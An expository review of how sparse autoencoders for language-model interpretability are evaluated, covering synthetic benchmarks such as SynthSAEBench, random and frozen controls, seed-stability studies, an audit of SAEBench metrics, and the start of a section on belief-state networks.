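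The scores can disagree even in very small examples. Suppose two perpendicular features, with directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, always occur together with equal strength *x*, so that *h* = *x*(*W*₁ + *W*₂). A single latent with direction (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/√2 and strength √2*x* reconstructs every activation perfectly. It is active exactly when the features are, so its F1 is also 1. But its cosine with each feature is only 1/√2, or 0.71. This solution even has a lower L1 penalty than using one latent per feature, because 1.41*x* is less than 2*x*. No method could recover the two separate directions from these data, since every activation lies on the same line, and one could reasonably say that there is only one feature.

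The case where one feature implies another is more awkward. Suppose *W*₁ stands for "animal" and *W*₂ for "dog", both with strength 1, and a quarter of the texts about animals are about dogs. The correct dictionary uses one latent for other animals and two for dogs, so its average penalty is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. Another dictionary uses *W*₁ for other animals and (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/√2 for dogs. It also reconstructs everything perfectly, but its average penalty is only 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.41 = 1.10. Its apparent "animal" latent has exactly the right direction but doesn't activate for dogs, so its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.86. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it means that somebody who used the latent to detect animals would miss every dog.

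### A large simulation with realistic complications

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulates 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a random direction, which the program adjusts slightly to reduce overlaps. To produce an activation, the program draws a number for each feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between features, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds are set for feature frequencies ranging from 40% of activations down to 0.05%.

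About two thirds of the features also belong to trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be active together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Finally, the program draws a strength for each active feature and adds up the results. On average, 34 features are active at once.

The team trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 200 million activations each. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, too few to hold every feature, because the team expects dictionaries for real models to be too small as well. The table shows results from the benchmark's website, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, for dictionaries with an average of 25 active latents, which is roughly the number of active features among the 4,096 most common.

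| Variant | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had the worst F1, while Matryoshka had the best F1 and the second-worst reconstruction. A developer who could see only the explained variance, as with a real model, would have picked Matching Pursuit.

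To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other variants reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, even as its MCC and F1 fell. Its step-by-step search evidently gives it more ways to use accidental overlaps to reconstruct an activation without identifying the features that make it up.

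F1 also depends heavily on the average number of active latents. When that number falls from 25 to 20, BatchTopK's F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.82, although its MCC hardly changes. More active latents increase recall but reduce precision. Decode Research reports both settings, reasoning that a user can pick whichever works best, but with a real model the user would have to pick without knowing the F1.

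For comparison, the team used labels to train a probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. This comparison slightly favours the probes, because the team tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted a latent as active whenever its strength was above zero. Even so, the probes show that the activations contained nearly all the information about these features in a form a linear readout could use.

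### Three features out of 3,200

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler simulation with much worse results. They gave 3,200 independent features random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They set the sparse autoencoders to have 3,200 latents with 20 active at a time, matching the simulation, although nobody would know the right numbers for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between it and the nearest latent was above 0.8.

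When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although each of these three variants explained about 67% of the variance.

The team then made the frequencies uneven, so that the most common feature appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four variants now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

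These figures are worse if rare features matter as much as common ones. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK could therefore have missed most of the features and still found almost all of those present in a typical activation. That would still be a problem for safety research, because a feature related to deception might be very rare in ordinary text.

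The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising because they differ only in whether the limit applies to each activation or to a whole batch. The number of active features in the simulation also varies, typically between about 11 and 29, which should suit BatchTopK's flexible limit. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

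### Why the simulators give such different pictures

The most important difference is probably how closely the random directions are crowded together. The cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and the same calculation gives about 0.36 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions.

The effect on a simple readout is large. If every active feature has strength 1, the 20 active features produce noise along the direction of an absent feature, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. By chance, about 40 absent features will then appear to be present at full strength, twice as many as are really present. For SynthSAEBench the noise is about √(34/768) = 0.21, and an absent feature appears at full strength only about once in 60 activations. An encoder can learn to do better than this readout, but its problem is much harder in 100 dimensions.

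Activations with few dimensions are also easier to reconstruct with the wrong features. Twenty directions chosen at random can capture about 20% of the variance in 100 dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder can use the most useful 20 of 3,200 directions. In 768 dimensions, 25 random directions would capture only about 3%.

The two evaluations also treat rare features differently. The 4,096 latents in SynthSAEBench cannot cover all 16,384 features. Its scores compare each latent with a feature that it resembles, so a rare feature that no latent resembles does not lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues used enough latents to cover every feature and counted every feature that was missed. Their rarest features were also more than a hundred times as rare as those in SynthSAEBench.

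An average cosine and a count of latents above a threshold can give opposite impressions of the same dictionary. An MCC of 0.76 could mean that every latent has a cosine of 0.76 with its feature, so none passes the threshold of 0.8, or that about 70% of the latents match their features perfectly and the rest are no better than random. A random dictionary scores above zero because a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest feature in SynthSAEBench.

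These differences do not explain everything, because the two teams also got conflicting results on the same simulator. Korznikov and colleagues reran their four variants on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine similarity between true and learned features at their closest match. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. With 100 active latents, Matryoshka was again last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of their five variants, which did not include plain TopK. The two teams did not use identical scores, and their training also differed. Korznikov and colleagues carried over the settings from their own simulation, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted some of theirs to the benchmark and gave Matryoshka an extra loss to revive inactive latents. A variant's rank may therefore depend partly on how well the team tuned it.

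### More active latents than dimensions

Two smaller simulations help explain when reconstruction is uninformative. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. With about 4 active latents, TopK recovered all 22 in each of three runs, while the best standard autoencoder recovered 77%. With 13 active latents, TopK recovered only 11%, although its reconstruction error was 46 times smaller than the standard version's. Eight suitable directions are enough to reconstruct any point in 8 dimensions, so an autoencoder with 13 active latents has little need to find the right features. TopK's success in these simulations depends on a good choice of *k*, the number of active latents.

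Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the standard autoencoder on 256 features in 64 dimensions. Some features came in pairs in which one could occur only with the other, as with dogs and animals. Theory predicts that for a single such pair, the best possible solution merges the two features. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders and found no merged pairs under a strict definition, but no autoencoder recovered all the features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet in a typical run half of the features had no latent with a cosine above 0.5 to 0.7. The results barely changed when Plascencia doubled the training time for one group of 20 autoencoders or used a more common training procedure.

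The autoencoders were not very sparse, so this failure may be less serious than it looks. On average, between four and eight features were active at a time, compared with roughly 75 to 120 latents. Even if many of these latents were only faintly active, they outnumbered the dimensions, so the near-perfect reconstruction is unsurprising. The experiment is good evidence that the L1 penalty can fail to produce a sparse solution at these settings, but weaker evidence about variants that directly limit the number of active latents.

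### When failure in a simulation carries over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions, which is true by construction in the simulation. They argue that a variant that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues reason similarly that a more realistic simulation would be harder, since most variants already failed with independent features.

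The argument requires the simulation to be easier than a real model in every respect that matters, but crowding may make it harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. Overlap falls quickly as dimensions are added and rises very slowly with the number of features. They calculate that even ten trillion random directions would overlap less than their features do in a model with 6,000 dimensions. The simulation with 100 dimensions is far more crowded than any of these cases. Real networks can also learn to arrange their features to limit harmful overlaps, which is not possible when the directions are random. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues, for example, placed five features in a pentagon.

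So a variant could fail in one of these simulations and still work on a real model. But the simulations provide several counterexamples to the more general claim that good reconstruction with few active latents shows that a dictionary has found the true features. Even one artificial counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that sparse autoencoders struggle even when every feature is a direction, so the fault lies with the autoencoders and how people train them. This weakens a common defense, which is that sparse autoencoders do poorly on real models because the models have features that are not simple directions. Curved or otherwise complicated features are not needed to explain the poor results, but real models may still have them, and both problems could easily occur together.

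The failures also do not contradict the theorems that guarantee recovery, which apply to narrower conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an ideal autoencoder can recover every feature when two or more are almost never active at once, if it has enough latents and the features do not overlap in a harmful way. The guarantee in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also requires a limit on the number of features in each example. The larger simulations had 20 or 34 active features on average. Plascencia therefore interprets the null result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what training achieves, rather than proof that recovery is impossible.

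### When success carries over

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns researchers had seen in real models, which is the best evidence that it resembles them. Matryoshka does well on tests of its latents despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on those tests. JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally, supervised probes beat sparse autoencoders, and increasing the number of active latents raises recall but lowers precision. This is encouraging, but the patterns were known before the benchmark existed, so none of them was a prediction. The comparison also relies on indirect scores for the real models, and some of those scores are unreliable.

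Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. Their main results held under most changes to these settings, with Matryoshka still ahead on F1 and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. But when they made the strength of each feature vary much more, the standard L1 version, usually among the worst, had the best MCC, which they could not explain. If real features vary that much in strength, the benchmark's usual ranking by MCC could be misleading.

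TopK's 99.9% recovery in the smaller simulation raises the same doubt. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained TopK autoencoders were not clearly better than versions with random, frozen parts, and they concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified simulation. That conclusion may be too strong. The scores available for real models do not measure recovery directly, so TopK might recover more true features there without scoring higher.

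*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a March 2026 experiment that tested how far direct optimization could raise the benchmark's scores. One of the benchmark's developers gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, which proposed changes, ran experiments and wrote up the results in a loop. It raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and within another day it reached 0.97, matching the supervised probes. The earlier gap therefore came mostly from how the sparse autoencoders were designed, although it had looked like a basic limitation of the method.

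Claude's most original change was a second encoding step, based on a 2010 method, that corrects the latents by comparing the first reconstruction with the activation. One correction helped, but using more than three made the latents match the true features less well, even though it increased the explained variance. Matching Pursuit had a similar effect.

The MCC improved less, from 0.78 to 0.84, partly because the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. A dictionary of the 4,096 most common true directions would score 1, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a similar one as a perfect control. But training for reconstruction does not produce this dictionary, because a latent can reduce the error by tilting towards features that the dictionary has no room for. When the developer supplied the true feature strengths and trained only the decoder, the MCC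 reached about 0.87. A latent can therefore be active at almost exactly the right times and still point in a somewhat wrong direction, which matters if researchers want to change the model's behaviour by adding that direction to its activations.

The improvements have not been confirmed on language models. When tested on them, the second encoding step seemed to break at the setting that worked best in the simulation, and at weaker settings the developer could not distinguish its effect from noise. A reader reported an even higher F1 of 0.989 from another search with Claude, using a rule that switches off latents whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. This is better than the supervised probes, but the reader had not tried it on a real model. The developer suspected that much of Claude's gain came from fitting one particular simulator, and planned to build simulators with different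 properties to find out.

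## Random controls and unreliable scores for sparse autoencoders on real models

Without a list of a real language model's true features, researchers use substitute scores, which a dictionary of true features ought to do well on. SAEBench, a suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, collects many of these scores, and developers use it to compare new designs with old ones. Apart from reconstruction, its main scores are these:

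- Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate texts with some property, such as being in French, from other texts, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with one latent or a handful suggests that the dictionary has an entry close to that property.
- In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a description of it. Another language model uses the description to predict which new texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
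- RAVEL edits the latents for a word such as "Paris" to change one attribute in the model's answers, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language. A "cause" score measures the intended change, an "isolation" score measures how well the other attributes stay the same, and a "disentanglement" score averages the two.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier for, say, profession, which researchers train on data where profession and gender always go together. They delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
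- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions, and deletes the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is how much further that classifier's accuracy falls than the others'.

A dictionary might do well on any of these without containing the model's features. Null controls give an idea of how well.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

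Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the simulation with 3,200 features, built three controls by restricting what part of a sparse autoencoder can learn. In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations each latent responds to, and training can adjust only the latent's threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen decoder, a latent's direction can change, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. If a training step breaks this limit, the program moves the direction back.

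The team trained these controls on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. The controls scored close to fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's disentanglement score). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

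However, no single control achieved all of these results. The table shows averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK variant with 160 active latents.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
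| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well on sparse probing but poorly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Even the frozen decoder contained some information about the data, because its random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. Across two models and several layers and designs, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, real differences in the remaining comparisons could easily have been missed.

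The editing scores are also less impressive than they look. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it gets 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving everything else alone. One autoencoder with a frozen decoder on Llama 3 8B had an explained variance of 0 and a sparse probing accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. At that layer of Llama, and at a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The controls matched the trained autoencoders at these two layers mainly because editing barely worked for any of them.

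### Shuffled and untrained autoencoders

In a May 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin tried two cruder controls on a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One kept the trained encoder but shuffled the directions among the latents. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

| Version | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretation | RAVEL disentanglement | SCR | TPP |
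|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling had no effect on sparse probing or automated interpretation because both use only the latents' strengths, which come from the encoder. The frozen decoder did well on sparse probing, but its encoder was free to learn, so it is a weak null control for this score. The frozen encoder is a stricter control, and it did worse, with 0.64 against 0.72 on sparse probing. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

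Random encoders still do much better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because a few latents among tens of thousands of random ones will correlate with almost any concept. Random weights can achieve a sparse probing accuracy of 0.74, which someone unaware of this might mistake for a weak but real success.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

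In the cases where editing worked, the soft-frozen decoder was the only control that matched full training. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it cannot have found the model's features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature.

This rules out exact alignment, but a latent can still move a long way towards a feature. Let *r* be its random starting direction and *f* the direction of a feature. In so many dimensions the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The latent can move to

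*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*,

which has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with *r*, as the rule requires. Its cosine with *f* is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Such a latent is a blurred copy of the feature, and the encoder, which has no restrictions, can learn when to activate it.

The team's tests with tighter limits suggest that this movement matters. With a limit of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 with a feature, but the editing score was already 0.68. It rose to 0.71 with a limit of 0.9 and 0.73 with a limit of 0.8. A frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56, so the first small movement closed about three quarters of the gap between random and fully trained directions. If random directions were enough, freezing the decoder should have made little difference. The soft-frozen result is good evidence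 that editing tolerates very inaccurate directions, so a high editing score shouldn't be treated as proof that the directions are accurate.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of the training steps it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. They suggest that ordinary autoencoders may also work mainly by making small adjustments to random directions. This can be tested, because dictionaries from different seeds should then have almost nothing in common. If two autoencoders start from different random directions *r*₁ and *r*₂, and each moves a latent as far as the limit allows towards the same feature, the cosine between the two latents is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

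### Dictionaries from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights, and measured how many latents they shared. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

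By this rule, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Nearly fixed random directions could not produce nearly this much overlap, so much of what these autoencoders learned must have come from the activations. But the overlap is far lower than we would expect if the method recovered a unique list of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

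Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Failing to find a concept in a single dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

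Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to find out which latents recur. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

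The unstable latents differed in direction between runs but spanned much the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Like the round cloud of formality and cheerfulness, the plane had no preferred axes that the method could identify. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

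Stability across seeds is also a poor guide to accuracy. The standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty was the most stable design tested, with 81% of its latents stable and 0.3% unstable at a similar level of sparsity. In SynthSAEBench, the same design had the lowest average cosine similarity with the true features. An L1 penalty can favour a wrong solution, such as one that merges "dog" with "animal", whatever the seed. Both seed studies also kept the training data and their order fixed, so they did not test whether different data would produce similar dictionaries.

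### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Another control trains the autoencoder normally, but on a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others they kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start) or used the model as it was before training. As a stricter control, they took the trained model and gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

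They scored the latents with a form of automated interpretation. A language model is given a latent's description and texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with fresh vectors scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random networks had clearly lower interpretation scores than the trained ones.

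These scores are not necessarily wrong. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers preserve much of that information. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*,

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths *z*. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for a particular word, and a description naming that word will predict its activity very well. Automated interpretation measures how well the description fits the latent, but not whether the network learned anything in order to produce it.

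Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token *i*, its entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts, but it stayed low in random networks. The control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction.

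According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the study's findings but attributed them partly to the procedure that generated and scored the descriptions. Heap and colleagues mention two earlier experiments that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, automated interpretation separated trained from random one-layer networks. In the other, autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues stress that they do not claim autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

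Seed stability distinguishes trained models from random ones better than automated interpretation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents almost disappeared, although automated interpretation could still give high scores. The loss of stable latents is a little surprising, because latents for individual words ought to recur across runs. Different runs may have covered different words, because the dictionaries had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

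### Comparisons with methods that use labels

If latents correspond to concepts that a model uses, they should help people detect those concepts and change the model's behaviour. Chanin summarises three comparisons from 2025 in which simpler methods did better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on latents, which did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model towards a concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than using a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related detection task, and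 announced that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results weaken the practical case for sparse autoencoders, but they do not directly test whether the latents are true features. A dictionary could contain the right features and still do worse than the competing methods if the label combines several of them. For example, a model might represent capital L and lowercase l separately, while the label covers both. The competing methods also need someone to name the concept and collect examples, whereas a dictionary might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, which is one of its main attractions.

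The dispute over steering has continued. *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous page on Stanford's website, mentions a reply to AxBench. According to the reply's title, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. For detection, developers have since turned the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues into a new SAEBench score, sae-probes, which applies sparse probing to 113 datasets instead of five.

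### Scoring one autoencoder five times

Developers usually improve sparse autoencoders in small steps, so a useful score has to detect small differences. Chanin's audit first ran each SAEBench test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed, so any variation in the results was noise.

If a score has a standard deviation of *s* between seeds, the difference between the scores of two autoencoders tested once each has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Because *s* is an estimate from only five runs, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the smallest reliable difference is about 3.93*s*.

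| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference for TPP is almost as large as the score itself. For sparse probing with one latent, that difference is slightly larger than the 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder, so a single run of each would not have been enough to distinguish them.

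RAVEL's disentanglement score averages its cause and isolation scores but is much steadier than either. Its standard deviation was 0.001, compared with 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation. The errors in the two scores must almost cancel, so a run that changes the intended attribute more also disturbs the other attributes more, by nearly the same amount.

### Scores that fall during training

Longer training should normally improve a sparse autoencoder, so a good score should rise as training continues. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL's disentanglement score all rose. TPP fell for all four autoencoders at settings that delete 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even at its standard setting of 10 latents,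 so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that training was making them worse.

These four autoencoders were deliberately very different. To imitate a more typical comparison, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many smaller nested dictionaries each training step used, with three seeds for each variant. The audit divided the variance of 34 scores into parts due to the variant, the seed and fluctuations during training. The variants accounted for more than 20% of the total variance in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would exceed less than once in 1,000 trials.

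Four of the seven were basic measurements, three of reconstruction and one of the share of latents that are ever active. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Even on these seven, no variant was consistently best. The variant with one nested dictionary did best on the four basic measurements for every seed, while the variant with two always did best on sae-probes with five latents.

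The rank correlation between pairs of scores averaged 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and only 0.08 for the similar ones. Sparse probing scores with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. As with the methods for ordering cells, the best design depends on the score, and here it even depends on the setting used for a single score.

### A perfect dictionary below 11 trained ones

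A score could pass these tests and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench's simulated activations, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity. He then compared their scores on artificial versions of the SAEBench tests with their true quality. A sparse probing task might involve detecting whether feature 1,347 was present, and a TPP task used four features with the same parent. Automated interpretation and RAVEL require real language, so the audit could not include them.

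Sparse probing tracked the match between true and learned directions fairly well. For features that the dictionary had room for, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. Sparse probing was much less useful for telling good autoencoders apart. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosines with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

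TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality for features that the dictionary had room for. The correlation was 0.42 for features that it had no room for, even though those features should have been irrelevant. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 when it deleted 10 latents. When it deleted 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

The clearest failure involved an oracle, a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the 4,096 most common true directions and the exact strength of each feature. Even at its standard setting, SCR ranked this oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. A possible reason is that a perfect dictionary keeps the unwanted feature in a single latent, but the test deletes ten, and the other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. This would also explain why 500 deletions lower the scores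 of good dictionaries so much.

SCR had easily distinguished the trained autoencoder on Gemma from the versions with shuffled directions and random weights, but it could not identify the best possible dictionary. Null controls test only whether a metric can detect useless dictionaries, and a developer choosing between two good designs also needs it to score good ones accurately. SCR's correlation with true quality also depended on the simulator's settings. It was 0.90 when the strengths of features varied more and −0.10 when features were more common, though each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders.

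### The scores that survived

Chanin advises against using SCR, TPP, and RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores, and recommends reconstruction, both forms of sparse probing, automated interpretation, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The recommended metrics differ greatly in what they can establish.

Reconstruction gives the most precise comparisons, but in the simulations, several autoencoders reconstructed activations well with the wrong features. Automated interpretation scores are fairly steady and improve with training, but they don't depend on the latents' directions and can be high for a random network. RAVEL's disentanglement score does depend on the directions, but autoencoders with a soft-frozen decoder scored as well as fully trained ones. Nobody has compared the RAVEL score with known features, and SAEBench supports it only for Gemma 2 2B.

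The audit found that sae-probes was the most reliable score apart from reconstruction. Chanin attributes this to its 113 datasets, which reduce the effect of any one dataset's peculiarities, and to cross-validation, which chooses the classifier's settings by testing them on held-out data. Random weights still scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the trained autoencoder, so results can be interpreted only alongside such a control. Like other forms of sparse probing, sae-probes does not test whether adding a latent's direction to the activations would have the expected effect. It also needs labelled examples of every concept, so it cannot directly check whether a latent represents an unlabelled one.

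## Networks whose hidden states are known in advance

Researchers can test a discovery method on a real network trained on a task so simple that they can calculate the ideal internal state for every input. The calculated states give them an expected answer to compare with the method's output, which they don't have for a language model. The test is also more realistic than one on simulated activations, because training determines how the network arranges its activations. But the network might solve the task without representing the state that the researchers calculated.

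### Belief states and their geometry

A hidden Markov model is a random process that can generate such training data. At each step it is in one of a few hidden states, emits a token with probabilities that depend on that state, and then stays in that state or moves to another. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best work out the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, and it contains all the information that past tokens provide about future ones.

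Suppose there are two states, A and B. State A emits "x" 80% of the time and "y" 20%, B does the reverse, and after each token the process stays where it is with probability 90%. At the start, each state has probability 0.5. After an "x", Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The process may then move, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "x" would raise this to 0.84, while a "y" would lower it to 0.43.

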